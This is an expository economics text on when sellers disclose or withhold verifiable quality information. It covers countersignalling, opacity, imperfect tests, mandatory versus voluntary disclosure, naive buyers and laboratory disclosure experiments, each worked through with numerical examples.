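A seller with a good reputation may withhold a certificate for fear of looking insecure. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) called this *countersignalling*, and predicted that the best types would be less likely than middling types to send costly signals. Harbaugh and To (2017), in *False Modesty*, found that the same thing can happen when disclosure is free. The certificate must be coarse, showing only that quality is at least some standard s, and buyers must have some information of their own, such as word of mouth.

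In their example, quality q is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a buyer has heard a good report of the seller with probability q and a bad report otherwise. If nobody discloses, a buyer who has heard a good report expects a quality of 2/3, and one who has heard a bad report expects 1/3. On average, then, a silent seller gets

q(2/3) + (1 − q)(1/3) = 1/3 + q/3

Among sellers who stay silent, better ones get more because more of their buyers have heard good things. Suppose buyers suspect that anyone who shows a certificate has only just met the standard, s. If s = 0.4, a seller who discloses gets 0.4. Staying silent gets a seller of quality 0.4 a price of 0.47 and a seller of quality 0.9 a price of 0.63, so no seller discloses. The same holds for any standard below 0.5. The buyers' suspicion is reasonable because, of the sellers who qualify, those who barely do so have the worst reputations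 and therefore the most to gain from a certificate.

Harbaugh and To also give a version in which good reports are concentrated more heavily on the best sellers. In one equilibrium, sellers with quality between 0.4 and 0.87 show the certificate. Those above 0.87 rely on their reputation, and those below 0.4 have no certificate to show. Buyers use what they have heard to tell the silent best sellers from the silent worst ones, though imperfectly. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in both versions, so a good seller may have to guess how buyers will interpret a certificate.

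Raising the standard removes the problem and can increase the number of sellers who disclose. If s is above 0.5 in the first version, a certificate is worth showing even to buyers who think the seller only just earned it. Adding a second certificate at 0.6 also works. Sellers above 0.6 show the higher certificate, so a seller without it is probably below 0.6, which makes the 0.4 certificate worth showing. Countersignalling therefore depends on a failure of the premise that proof is fine enough to separate a seller from worse ones.

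Harbaugh and To checked whether economists with doctorates used a title in their voicemail greetings. At universities with doctoral programmes, 6 out of 128 did, compared with 33 out of 121 at other universities. This fits the theory, though the more prestigious departments may just have less formal habits.

The law can also make silence a good sign. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) considers firms that investors can sue for hiding bad news. If the threat of a lawsuit makes firms disclose bad news, investors have reason to think that a silent firm has none, so a firm with good news has less need to announce it. The best firms then stay silent while the worst disclose, the reverse of what happens when proof is costly.

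Proving that one product is better than its rivals can sometimes make buyers think worse of the whole industry. A company that proved its cigarettes were less harmful than others would also remind smokers that cigarettes are harmful, and some might quit. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to disclose long-term harm, even if some brands were safer. The unravelling argument assumes that buyers already know what range of quality exists. If buyers overestimate the quality of every product, the best seller may prefer not to correct them.

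### Audiences that want different things

A seller may not know what its audience would like the evidence to show. *Silence is Safest*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Philip Bond and Yao Zeng, gives the example of a politician's tax returns. Some voters might admire a high income as a sign of success, while others might prefer a low one that explains why the politician paid so little tax.

The main example is a firm selling securities that knows how variable its cash flow is. Suppose variability runs from 0 to 1, and the firm is equally likely to meet an investor who pays $100 times the variability or one who pays $100 times (1 − variability). A firm at 0.9 that discloses will get either $90 or $10. If the silent firms are an even mix of very steady and very variable ones, both kinds of investor will pay a silent firm about $50. The average is $50 either way, but silence avoids the risk of getting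 only $10. A firm at 0.5 gets $50 from either investor when it discloses, so it has no risk to avoid.

In Bond and Zeng's equilibrium, firms at both extremes stay silent and those in the middle disclose. The standard unravelling argument assumes that every seller wants to move buyers' opinion in the same direction, which is not true here. For this silence to persist, firms must be both uncertain about their audience and averse to risk. If they cared only about the average price, one could still rank them by how much they expected to gain from disclosure, and the firm with the most to gain would start the unravelling. Investors' dislike of risk, by contrast, encourages disclosure, because investors pay less for a firm they know little about.

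A firm can have a similar problem when it knows its audiences well but cannot speak to them separately. Record profits please investors but encourage a union to ask for higher wages. If the firm expects to lose more to the union than it would gain from investors, it has a reason to withhold its best results.

### A buyer who sets the price

In the basic argument, the seller gets the full value of whatever quality it proves. But a single buyer who names the price can take that value for himself. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies situations like this, where one side can produce evidence and the other then sets the terms.

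Suppose Akerlof's market has only one buyer, who makes each owner a single offer. Each car is worth 50% more to the buyer than to its owner, and the owners' values are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000. If an owner proves that his car is worth $6,000 to him, the buyer, who would pay up to $9,000, will offer only $6,000, and the owner gains nothing from the sale. If all the owners stay silent, the buyer makes no offer worth accepting, for the reason Akerlof gave.

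An owner can do better with a vague statement. Suppose every owner whose car is worth between $5,000 and $10,000 to him proves only that it falls in this range. The average car in the range is worth $11,250 to the buyer. The buyer's best offer is $10,000, because he would lose the better cars if he offered less, and he still makes $1,250 on average. The owner of the $6,000 car gains $4,000. Owners of cars worth between $2,500 and $5,000 can do the same with their own range, and so can owners of cheaper cars with successively lower ranges.

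The owner of the best car in the range gets $10,000, which is what the car is worth to him, and he would get the same if he proved its exact value. The premise about motive fails because proving higher quality brings no extra profit. He therefore has no reason to leave the group, and unravelling never starts. Buyers can't use the reasoning that let buyers of Grossman's apples read "at least six" as exactly six.

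Ali and colleagues show that when sellers who could prove good quality gain by staying silent, almost any result is possible under fairly general conditions, from complete silence to full disclosure. The best, middling and worst sellers may all be silent or vague, so buyers can infer little about quality from silence alone. The same holds when the customer has the evidence. A shopper who proves to a monopolist exactly how much she values a product will pay that amount, but she may get a lower price by proving only that her valuation lies in a certain range.

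Ali and colleagues apply this to insurance. In 2008 the United States barred health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results, partly out of concern that customers who were free to disclose their results would in practice be forced to. They find that when a single insurer sets the terms, freedom to disclose can leave customers better or worse off than a ban, depending on which equilibrium arises.

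## Opacity: quality that is unknown, unprovable or badly measured

In the cases so far, good sellers could prove their quality but found it too expensive or did not want to. *Opacity* covers cases where the seller does not know the product's quality, cannot prove it, or can prove it only with a test too narrow or too unreliable to separate good products from bad. How far the unravelling argument still holds depends on how many sellers are in this position and whether buyers can identify them.

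### Sellers who may have no evidence

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, wanted to explain why managers withhold earnings forecasts whose disclosure would move the share price but not affect the firm's future earnings. In the resulting model, as Smith describes it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, investors know that some managers have no forecast, but a manager without one cannot prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and hope investors believe he has no forecast. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, showed that the outcome is partial disclosure.

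Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, had already worked out a similar model for products. A manufacturer tests a new design for durability. The product may break after 100 uses or after 1,000, but it may also fail on the first use because the test did not suit the design, in which case the manufacturer learns nothing. It can then label the product "quality unknown", but it can also use that label after a bad result, or say that it never ran the test. Golding points out that buyers will usually catch a seller who exaggerates quality but will rarely catch one who falsely claims not to know it.

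Take quality spread evenly from 0 to 1 again. Suppose that each seller has proof of its quality with probability p, whether the quality is good or bad, and that buyers know p but not which sellers have proof. Sellers with proof disclose it if their quality is above the threshold t. The silent sellers then come from two groups. A share 1 − p of all sellers has no proof, and their average quality is 1/2. A share pt has proof of a quality below t, and their average is t/2. Silence is worth the average over both groups:

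[(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A seller exactly at the threshold gets the same price whether it discloses or not, so this must equal t. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

(1 − p)(1 − t)² = t²

Write s for the square root of 1 − p. Taking the square root of both sides then gives

t = s/(1 + s)

The share of all sellers who stay silent works out at exactly s.

| Chance that a seller has proof (p) | Threshold, and price of silence (t) | Sellers who are silent | Silent sellers who are hiding a result |
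|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

So when buyers are unsure whether a seller has proof of quality, some sellers that have it stay silent. Even when only half of the sellers have proof, more than half of those disclose. Smith shows that for any continuous spread of quality, there is a single threshold above which sellers with proof disclose, and that it is always below the average quality. A seller that can prove above-average quality will therefore disclose it, however few others have proof.

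The doubt fades slowly, though, as more sellers have proof. When one seller in a hundred lacks proof, ten in a hundred stay silent, and nine of those ten have proof but withhold it. For the threshold to fall to 0.01, only about one seller in 10,000 could lack proof.

Sellers who really have no evidence lose out. At p = 0.9 their products are worth 0.5 on average but sell for 0.24. That price is reasonable, since most silent sellers are hiding a bad result. Smith cites a finding that silence is worth less in equilibrium than under any other division of results into shown and hidden. At p = 0.9, silence would be worth about 0.29 if sellers hid only results below 0.1, and about 0.30 if they hid everything below 0.5.

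Opacity also weakens the incentive to make better products. An improvement raises a seller's price only if the seller has proof and the result is worth showing, and the chance of both is p(1 − t), or 1 − s. In Golding's model, firms therefore get about 68 per cent of the benefit of an improvement when p is 0.9, and 29 per cent when p is 0.5. Average quality is too low, as in a lemons market, even though buyers reason correctly.

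Smith shows that if quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the chance of disclosure depends on neither the average quality nor the spread. Sellers with proof are no more willing to show it in a market where products are known to be good, because buyers there also pay more for products whose quality is undisclosed.

Outside news can lead sellers to disclose results they had been hiding. Jung and Kwon consider investors who learn of bad news independently. Suppose p is 0.9 and a seller has been hiding a quality of 0.2, because buyers value the product at 0.24 when the seller is silent. A newspaper then reveals that the product's quality is below 0.3. Buyers would now value a silent seller's product at only 0.07, so the seller publishes its result to show that quality is not as low as they fear. This also reveals that it had the result all along.

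Buyers may instead learn that a silent seller has evidence without learning what it shows. Ebert and Schneider (2017) asked whether better-informed investors lead to more disclosure or less, and concluded that there is no simple answer. Suppose p is 0.9 and buyers discover half of the sellers who are hiding a result, after it is too late for those sellers to disclose. The threshold falls only from 0.24 to 0.21, because a silent seller who isn't discovered now seems more likely to have no evidence and gets 0.31, which partly offsets the risk of hiding a bad result.

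In *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, Dye (2015) finds that higher damages for hiding information lead to less disclosure in a wide range of cases. The model assumes that a seller caught hiding information must pay the buyer damages in proportion to the overpayment. In the uniform model with p at 0.9, the threshold rises from 0.24 to 0.30 if half of the sellers who hide a result have to refund what the buyer overpaid. Buyers pay more for a silent seller's product because they may get some of the money back, and a seller that might have to refund an overcharge is still no worse off than one that never overcharged. Hiding a bad result becomes unprofitable only when the expected damages exceed the overpayment.

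A seller could try to build a reputation for publishing every result. If buyers fully believed it, they would pay 0.5 instead of 0.24 when it said it had no result. But it would lose money each time it published a bad result, and in the uniform model the gain and the loss cancel exactly. Golding adds that a seller with such a reputation would be tempted to exploit it by selling a poor product as an untested one. He expects buyers to watch how often the seller claims to have no result and how those products turn out, but a run of good luck would make it easier for the seller to cheat. He thinks long contracts would help, because the seller would want a good record when they came up for renewal.

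Smith thinks the model suits drug and biotechnology companies, whose trials produce verifiable results at times investors can't predict. He doubts it explains earnings guidance, since a firm almost certainly knows something useful about its own earnings. Managers also disclose bad news more often than these models predict.

### Quality that nobody can prove

Suppose that every seller knows its quality but none can prove it. If buyers paid more for one claim than for another, every seller would make the claim that brought the higher price. All claims must therefore bring the same price, 0.5 in the uniform model. The best and worst sellers pool, and neither loses anything by staying silent. Buyers can no longer infer low quality from silence, because even the best seller would have no proof to show.

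This looks like the case where hardly any seller has evidence, but the outcome also depends on what sellers know. In Akerlof's own version of the car market, no cars sell because owners know how good their cars are and cannot prove it. If owners didn't know, each would value his car at the average, 1, and buyers would pay up to 1.5, so every car could be sold. Buyers still couldn't choose well, but they would avoid the market collapse that can occur when sellers have private knowledge they cannot prove.

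Stahl and Strausz (2017) describe markets where sellers know their quality but cannot credibly convey it, and they attribute the demand for independent certifiers to this problem. Until a certifier gains inside access, AI developers have the same problem with what Cihon and colleagues call Potemkin attributes, such as how rigorously a system was tested.

Grossman showed that a warranty can sometimes replace the missing proof, but Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, explain why it often won't. Their example is a house that may have water beneath it, which could damage the foundations. The seller could promise to pay if the buyer ever finds water. But the buyer worries about other defects too, and a promise to cover every possible defect would leave the seller with risks that the buyer is better placed to bear.

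Often some sellers can prove their quality and others can't, and buyers can't tell which are which. Smith notes that a manager who knows the firm's value but can't convey it credibly has the same effect as one who knows nothing. The formula for t therefore still applies, with p as the share of sellers who can prove what they know, provided they all stay in the market. Golding explains how the sellers who can't prove their quality make it easier for others to hide bad news. If some claims about a car are too technical for buyers to follow, a manufacturer can pretend that bad news it could easily explain is too technical as well.

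### Tests that measure too little

Suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the only test available certifies that it is at least 0.6. Before anyone discloses, a silent seller gets 0.5. Sellers that qualify have an average quality of 0.8, so they all show their certificates and get 0.8. The rest get 0.3, their average quality, and unravelling stops there because they have nothing to show. A perfect seller gets the same 0.8 as one that barely passed, because it can't prove that it is better. A seller of quality 0.59 gets only 0.3, because buyers can't distinguish it from the others that failed.

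If the test instead measures quality exactly up to 0.6 but gives all higher qualities the same score, unravelling is complete below that ceiling. A seller of quality 0.4 proves it and gets 0.4, and so on down to the worst. Sellers above the ceiling all get 0.8. An easy test may therefore leave most of a market unsorted. If a certificate proves only that quality is at least 0.1, nine sellers in ten show the same certificate, which is worth 0.55.

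These prices assume that buyers have heard nothing else about the sellers. If they have, the countersignalling that Harbaugh and To describe can keep sellers from using an easy certificate at all. Passing a tough test helps a seller more than passing an easy one, as Gill and Sgroi (2011), in *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer*, find for firms that have new products tested in public. However, sellers may not choose informative tests. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, expect simple pass/fail tests to dominate where sellers decide what to measure.

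A test can also measure one part of quality exactly and miss the rest. Suppose that a product's quality is the average of two unrelated parts, each spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that a test measures only the first. Sellers disclose all their scores, and buyers assume 0.5 for the second part. A product whose parts are 0.9 and 0 has a quality of 0.45 but sells for 0.70, while one whose parts are 0.2 and 1 has a quality of 0.60 but sells for 0.35. The worse product sells for more even though sellers disclosed every score.

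Other tests cover the right quality but make mistakes. Suppose that half of the sellers are good, with products worth 1, and half are poor, with products worth nothing. Good sellers always pass the test, and poor sellers pass one time in three. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a seller with a pass is good is

(1/2) / [(1/2) + (1/2)(1/3)] = 3/4

so a pass is worth 0.75. Sellers with a pass all show it, and silence is worth nothing because only poor sellers fail. Unravelling has done everything it can here, since each seller has disclosed all the good news it has. One in four of the products with a pass is still worthless.

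The value of a pass depends heavily on how common good sellers are. A pass is worth 0.96 if they make up nine in ten of the market, but only 0.25 if they make up one in ten, because most sellers who pass are then poor ones who passed by chance.

Silence is weaker evidence of poor quality when good sellers sometimes fail the test. If they pass only 80 per cent of the time, a pass is worth about 0.71 and silence 0.23. A good seller that has failed is in the same position as one with no evidence, and buyers can't distinguish it from poor sellers.

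Golding assumes that a firm cannot retake a test. If it can retake the test in private and show only a pass, a poor seller is more likely to obtain one. With three attempts, a poor seller passes at least once 70 per cent of the time, and a pass is worth 0.59. With ten, it almost always passes at least once, so almost every seller displays a certificate and the sellers are pooled again. A pass is then worth barely more than the 0.5 buyers would pay without a test.

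Requiring two passes in two attempts has the opposite effect. If the errors are independent, a poor seller passes both tests one time in nine, and the pair of passes is worth 0.9. A seller that shows only one pass when buyers know it took two tests reveals that it is poor. But if the test misses a particular kind of defect, it will probably miss it the second time too, so the extra pass adds little information.

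*Imperfect Product Testing and Market Size* (1994) reports that a small improvement in a test's accuracy can raise the profits of sellers with worse products, and finds cases where a test makes adverse selection worse. In the example with equal numbers of good and poor sellers, suppose that good sellers will not accept less than 0.74. If poor products pass 40 per cent of the time, a pass is worth at most 0.71, so the good sellers leave and a pass becomes worthless. If the test improves so that poor products pass only one time in three, a pass is worth 0.75, the good sellers return, and a third of the poor sellers get 0.75 instead of nothing.

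### Sellers who choose not to look

The sellers discussed so far lack evidence by chance. A seller may also choose not to test its product, and whether that is profitable depends on what buyers can see and what the law requires the seller to disclose.

Suppose that testing is free, that buyers cannot see whether a seller has tested, and that sellers may keep their results to themselves. A seller then has nothing to lose by testing, since it can hide a bad result. Buyers realise this, so they assume that every seller has tested and that any seller who claims not to know its quality is hiding its result. Unravelling then goes all the way to the worst seller.

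Now suppose the law requires sellers to disclose any test result they have, and they obey. Buyers can infer that a silent seller hasn't tested, because a seller with a bad result would have published it, so they pay the average price, 0.5. If the seller tested, it would get more after a good result and less after a bad one, but still 0.5 on average. It gains nothing by testing, so even a small cost or a dislike of risk will deter it. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, called this a paradox: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose."

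Golding shows how the cost of testing affects voluntary disclosure. Suppose the test reveals quality exactly. If nobody else tests, a silent seller gets 0.5. A seller that tests has an even chance of finding that its quality is above 0.5, in which case it gains 0.25 on average, so it will pay up to 0.125 for the test. If everyone else tests, buyers assume that a silent seller is the worst. A seller that tests then gets 0.5 on average instead of nothing, so it will pay up to 0.5. All sellers therefore test if the cost is below 0.125, and none do if it is above 0.5. In between, the market can settle with either everyone or no one testing.

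If a test costs 0.3, for example, and everyone tests, each seller is left with 0.2 on average, whereas all of them would get 0.5 if nobody tested. No seller gains by stopping alone, because buyers would take its silence for a bad result. Testing is pure waste in this model, because quality is fixed and buyers don't mind risk. If sellers had to disclose any test results, nobody would test at any positive cost. At a cost of 0.1, buyers would therefore know every seller's quality if disclosure were voluntary, but would learn nothing about individual sellers if it were mandatory.

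If buyers can see that a seller has run a test, the effect is much the same as a duty to disclose. Buyers will take silence after a test as a bad result, and unravelling will force the seller to reveal whatever it has found. The seller knows before testing that it can't count on hiding a bad result, so it can expect to receive only the average price less the cost of the test, which gives it a reason not to test.

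Bar-Gill and Porat point out that owners usually have some idea of what an investigation would find. Suppose a house is worth $300,000 if the ground is dry and $200,000 if there is water beneath it. Half of the owners correctly believe there is an 80 per cent chance that their ground is dry, and the other half correctly believe the chance is 40 per cent. A survey costs $5,000, and the law requires owners to disclose what it finds. If nobody orders a survey, buyers pay $260,000. An optimistic owner expects $280,000 from a surveyed house, or $275,000 after the fee, so he orders the survey. Buyers then know that a house without a survey belongs to a pessimist, and pay $240,000. The pessimist would also expect $240,000 after a survey, but would have to pay the fee, so he doesn't order one.

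Unravelling has partly returned. Buyers learn the exact quality of the houses whose owners were confident, but only the average quality of the rest. Houses without a survey are the most likely to have water under them. Bar-Gill and Porat find this pattern where bad news would let someone repair the damage. A duty to disclose leads owners of good houses to investigate unnecessarily, while owners of bad houses still don't investigate when they should.

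If owners can keep quiet, more of them investigate, but they disclose only good news. A buyer who isn't told about a defect can't do anything about it, unless the seller's silence is suspicious enough to justify acting anyway. In Bar-Gill and Porat's example, a buyer who is fairly sure that a silent seller has found termites may treat the whole property without knowing where they are.

Voluntary disclosure also becomes mandatory if a buyer asks "Did you investigate and get bad news?" and the law requires a truthful answer. Bar-Gill and Porat conclude that a voluntary rule works only if the seller may lie in reply. They cite Faure-Grimaud and colleagues (2009), who noted that credit-rating contracts protect a firm by keeping secret both its rating and the fact that it bought one. A firm with a bad rating can then pass for one that never asked for a rating.

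Economists disagree about whether disclosure should be mandatory or voluntary, mostly because they make different assumptions about what the information is for. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that society is better off when sellers must disclose. He assumes that sellers know no more than buyers before they investigate. Bar-Gill and Porat show that a duty to disclose is no longer ideal if sellers already have a hunch before they investigate, and that a voluntary rule is sometimes better, for instance when the cost of investigating varies between owners.

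Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, come closest to the case of safety. For any given amount of information that firms hold, buyers are better off if firms must disclose it. But firms learn more about their products' risks when they can stay silent about bad results, so a voluntary rule could be better overall. An earlier version, Polinsky and Shavell (2006), adds that the choice of rule doesn't matter under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm its product causes whether or not it was careless, because the firm bears the risk itself and doesn't mind revealing it. The trade-off remains under negligence, where a firm pays only if it was careless. Golding warns that some liability rules could discourage testing.

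Information about risk may be especially easy for managers to avoid. In *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology*, Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter apply Dye's model to managers who may know how variable their firm's cash flow will be. They argue that a manager could plausibly not know this, and that finding out takes investment. Managers who know the variability is low disclose it, and those who know it is high stay silent. When managers have to pay for the information, a law requiring them to disclose it may not increase disclosure.

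A law can require testing as well as disclosure, which stops firms from avoiding disclosure by not learning their quality but adds the cost of testing every product. In one of Golding's examples, a better production process would raise average quality by 0.25 at a cost of about 0.016, but no firm adopts it because buyers wouldn't notice. Mandatory testing makes the process worthwhile for firms, even if the test is inconclusive one time in four. Society gains 0.03 per product if the test costs 0.20, but loses 0.016 if it costs 0.25.

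### How much silence reveals under opacity

Buyers can learn from silence only to the extent that poor sellers are more likely to be silent than good ones. The table compares the two groups when half the sellers are good and half are poor, and sellers with evidence of good quality always show it.

| Situation | Good sellers who show nothing | Poor sellers who show nothing | Unravelling argument |
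|---|---|---|---|
| Every seller has exact proof | 0% | 100% | Intact |
| Testing is free and hidden, and disclosure is voluntary | 0% | 100% | Intact |
| Nine in ten sellers have proof | 10% | 100% | Weakened |
| Half of the sellers have proof | 50% | 100% | Weakened |
| Poor sellers pass the test one time in three | 0% | 67% | Weakened |
| The same test with ten private attempts | 0% | 2% | Almost defeated |
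| Nobody can prove anything | 100% | 100% | Defeated |
| Testing is costly and visible, and sellers have no hunches | 100% | 100% | Defeated |

Opacity doesn't prevent unravelling if buyers can tell which sellers have no evidence to disclose. Suppose one seller in ten is new and everybody knows its product is untested. Buyers pay it the average price for new sellers, and unravelling is complete among the other nine. If buyers couldn't tell which sellers were untested, almost a third of the market would stay silent.

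Buyers therefore need to know roughly how many sellers have evidence. Golding argues that in a market with many sellers, buyers can learn this by counting the silent ones. In the uniform model, if 32 per cent of sellers are silent, then about 10 per cent have no proof, since 0.32 squared is about 0.1. Buyers who began with a lower estimate of the share without proof would see more silence than they expected and raise their estimate. In a market with only four or five sellers, counting helps little, and a buyer would have to know enough about the industry to judge whether a good seller would have run the test.

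## Readers who do not treat silence as bad news

The buyers described so far mark down a silent seller by exactly the right amount, but many people don't. A *naive reader* understands a rating, but if a seller shows none, he assumes that its product is about average. He will pay more for a product with a good rating than for an unrated one, and less for a product with a bad rating, so a seller with a bad rating does better by hiding it.

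### How naive readers change the threshold

Take the uniform model again, with exact and free proof. A share a of buyers is sceptical and the rest, 1 − a, are naive. If sellers above the threshold t disclose, a sceptical buyer values a silent seller's product at t/2, and a naive buyer values it at 1/2. A seller that charges each buyer what he is willing to pay therefore gets, on average,

a(t/2) + (1 − a)(1/2)

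by staying silent. A seller at the threshold gets t from every buyer if it discloses. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives

t = (1 − a)/(2 − a)

| Sceptical buyers (a) | Disclosure threshold (t) | Average worth of a silent seller's product | What a naive buyer overpays for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

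When nine buyers in ten are sceptical, only the worst 9 per cent of sellers stay silent. When half are sceptical, the worst third do. Even if every buyer is naive and pays silent sellers the average price, sellers of above-average quality still disclose, because proof gets them more. Buyers' naivety can therefore explain why poor and middling sellers stay silent, but not why the best ones do.

A naive buyer loses most when almost everyone else is sceptical. The sceptics force all but the worst sellers to disclose, so the products he takes to be average are nearly worthless. Sceptical buyers don't protect him here, because the seller can charge him a different price. If sellers must charge everyone the same price, a silent seller earns most by charging 1/2 and selling only to naive buyers. The threshold is then (1 − a)/2, which is 0.25 when half of the buyers are sceptical.

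The formula also assumes that naive buyers know what the average product is worth. If they thought that any product for sale must be fairly good, and valued a silent seller's product at 0.8, the threshold would be 0.53 instead of 0.33 when half of the buyers are sceptical. Some sellers of above-average products would then stay silent too.

The threshold has the same form as when some sellers have no proof, t = s/(1 + s), but s is now the share of naive buyers instead of the square root of the share of sellers without proof. One naive buyer in ten therefore raises the threshold as much as one seller in a hundred without proof. Naive buyers pay silent sellers too much, whereas buyers who allow for sellers without proof pay them a fair price on average.

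Naivety also adds to the effect of a disclosure cost. If every buyer is sceptical, a cost of 0.05 per unit sold gives a threshold of 0.10. If disclosure is free but one buyer in ten is naive, the threshold is 0.09. With both the cost and the naive buyers, it is 0.18.

Buyers who never look at ratings have a different effect. Such a buyer pays the same price whether the seller discloses or not, so he neither rewards a good rating nor pays extra for silence. If a share b of buyers looks at ratings and all of them are sceptical, a seller at the threshold gains

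b(t − t/2) = bt/2

by disclosing. This is positive however small b is, so with free disclosure every seller still discloses. Nine buyers in ten could ignore the ratings without stopping the unravelling, whereas a single naive reader in ten stops it at 0.09.

Buyers who don't look matter more if disclosure costs c per unit sold, because sellers then disclose only when their quality is above 2c/b, where b is the share of buyers who look. At a cost of 0.05, this threshold is 0.10 if everyone looks and 0.20 if half do. If only one buyer in ten looks, no seller gains by disclosing.

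When disclosure is free, the threshold depends on the share of naive readers among buyers who look, and this share may change as a product reaches more people. The threshold is 0.09 if half of all buyers never look, 45 per cent are sceptical and 5 per cent are naive. It is the same if everyone looks and one in ten is naive.

### The inference in the laboratory

In real markets it is hard to tell whether a seller is silent because buyers are naive, because proof is expensive, or because the seller has none. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, removed the last two explanations by running the disclosure game in a laboratory at Harvard Business School, where 324 people played 45 rounds each.

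In each round, a computer paired the players at random and drew a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. One player, the sender, saw the number and chose either to report it or to skip. The sender could not lie, and reporting cost nothing. The other player, the receiver, saw either the number or a blank space and had to guess the number, in steps of a half. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was higher. Both players knew these rules, and receivers knew that a blank meant the sender had chosen not to report.

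This is the earlier example with five qualities. In theory, every sender with a quality of 2 or more reports it, and receivers guess 1 whenever they see a blank.

Senders reported more than 90 per cent of 4s and 5s and just over 80 per cent of 3s, but only 44.5 per cent of 2s and 11 per cent of 1s. Receivers who got no feedback after each round guessed between 2.2 and 2.3 on average when they saw a blank, although the hidden number averaged only 1.7 to 1.8. A sender with a 2 therefore had little or nothing to gain by reporting it. Unravelling began with the highest numbers, as theory predicts, but stopped near the point where senders did as well by staying silent as by reporting.

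The average guess without feedback is roughly what one would expect if about 40 per cent of receivers guessed 3, the average of all five numbers, and the rest correctly guessed the average of the numbers that senders withheld. With that share of naive buyers, the formula for the uniform model gives a threshold of about 0.29.

Jin and colleagues estimated naivety more carefully by treating receivers' beliefs as a mixture of correct and fully naive ones. Receivers could guess only in half-units, so the naive share in the sessions without feedback could be anywhere from about 3 to 59 per cent. When they estimated the share for each person, most people were close to either fully correct or fully naive, so it is reasonable to model buyers as two separate groups, as the formula does.

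Receivers might also guess too high for other reasons. Some did so even when they had seen the number, perhaps because they were confused or felt sorry for the sender. Jin and colleagues measured how often this happened and found that it couldn't explain the guesses after a blank. In additional sessions at New York University, they had a computer play the sender so that no other person's earnings were at stake. Guesses did not fall, although only 26 people took part.

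Raising the stakes didn't make receivers more careful either. In a further round that paid ten times as much, they still fell about 9 per cent short of the best payoff they could expect, which was not significantly different from before. Senders, however, made smaller mistakes when the stakes were higher.

The pattern was much the same with secret numbers from 1 to 10. In sessions with 84 people and no feedback, guesses after a blank averaged 3.4, while the numbers senders hid averaged 2.6. Senders reported 41 per cent of 3s, close to the rate for 2s in the shorter game.

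### Why senders understand the game better than receivers

After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked the players what they thought others had done. Senders knew roughly how receivers treated silence. In the sessions with fixed roles and no feedback, senders estimated that receivers' average guess after silence was 2.27, and the actual average was 2.24. Senders' decisions to report or stay silent mostly matched these beliefs.

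Receivers knew less about senders. In the sessions without feedback, they thought senders had reported about 27 per cent of 2s, when the true figure was about 42 per cent. They also underestimated how often senders reported 3s. They therefore overestimated the share of blanks that stood for 2s and 3s, and guessed too high. Players who believed the hidden numbers were higher tended to guess higher.

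In some sessions each player switched between the two roles at random, and the same group of people did well as senders and badly as receivers, so a difference in intelligence doesn't fully explain the contrast. A sender only has to compare his number with the guess he expects if he says nothing. A receiver has to imagine what senders with each possible number would have done, and then infer which numbers could have led to the blank. Psychologists and economists call this contingent thinking, and people find it difficult in other settings too, such as voting games.

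Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, tried to make it easier for receivers to infer bad news from silence by giving the sender two numbers to disclose or withhold instead of one. A receiver who sees a 5 next to a blank has an obvious clue that the sender chose what to show. For example, a firm might sell in Boston and New York but tell investors only about its New York results. Farina and Leccese expected investors to be more suspicious about Boston in this case than if the firm operated only there and said nothing.

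They had 120 students play 50 rounds without feedback, half of them with one secret number and half with two. Each number was again between 1 and 5, and a sender with two could show both, one or neither. Adding the second number made senders disclose bad news more often. They showed 33.4 per cent of 1s and 2s, compared with 16.5 per cent when they had only one number. They disclosed high numbers about equally often in both cases.

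Receivers did not become more sceptical, though. Whether there was one number or two, they guessed close to 3, the plain average, when they saw a blank. Questions about beliefs, with a prize for accuracy, showed that senders had expected more suspicion than they met. Nobody got feedback, so the senders never found out that they were wrong.

The mistake was expensive. In this experiment a sender earned

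110 − 20(5 − g)^1.4

points, where g is the receiver's guess. A sender who revealed a 2, and whose receiver guessed accordingly, earned 17 points. With a guess of 3 he would have earned 57. Sellers may therefore disclose bad news because they fear a suspicion that buyers don't actually feel. Openness of this kind might not last once sellers learn how buyers respond, although the experiment didn't test that.

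### Why some experiments found unravelling

Earlier experiments supported the theory more strongly. Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) studied markets where a seller could auction an item with or without revealing its quality. According to Jin and colleagues, the quality and prices of items sold "blind" both unravelled. Buyers in these markets bid against one another, whereas each receiver in the newer experiments guessed alone.

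Learning is a better explanation for the difference than competition between buyers. Farina and Leccese report that unravelling was incomplete in these auctions too, mainly because buyers were unsophisticated, but that the gap tended to disappear as people learned. Competition is unlikely to explain the difference because the highest bidder sets the price, and for an item of hidden quality that will often be the most trusting bidder. A single naive bidder among several could therefore keep silence profitable. Jin and colleagues add that auctions, particularly those where the winner pays his own bid, introduce other biases that could affect what sellers disclose.

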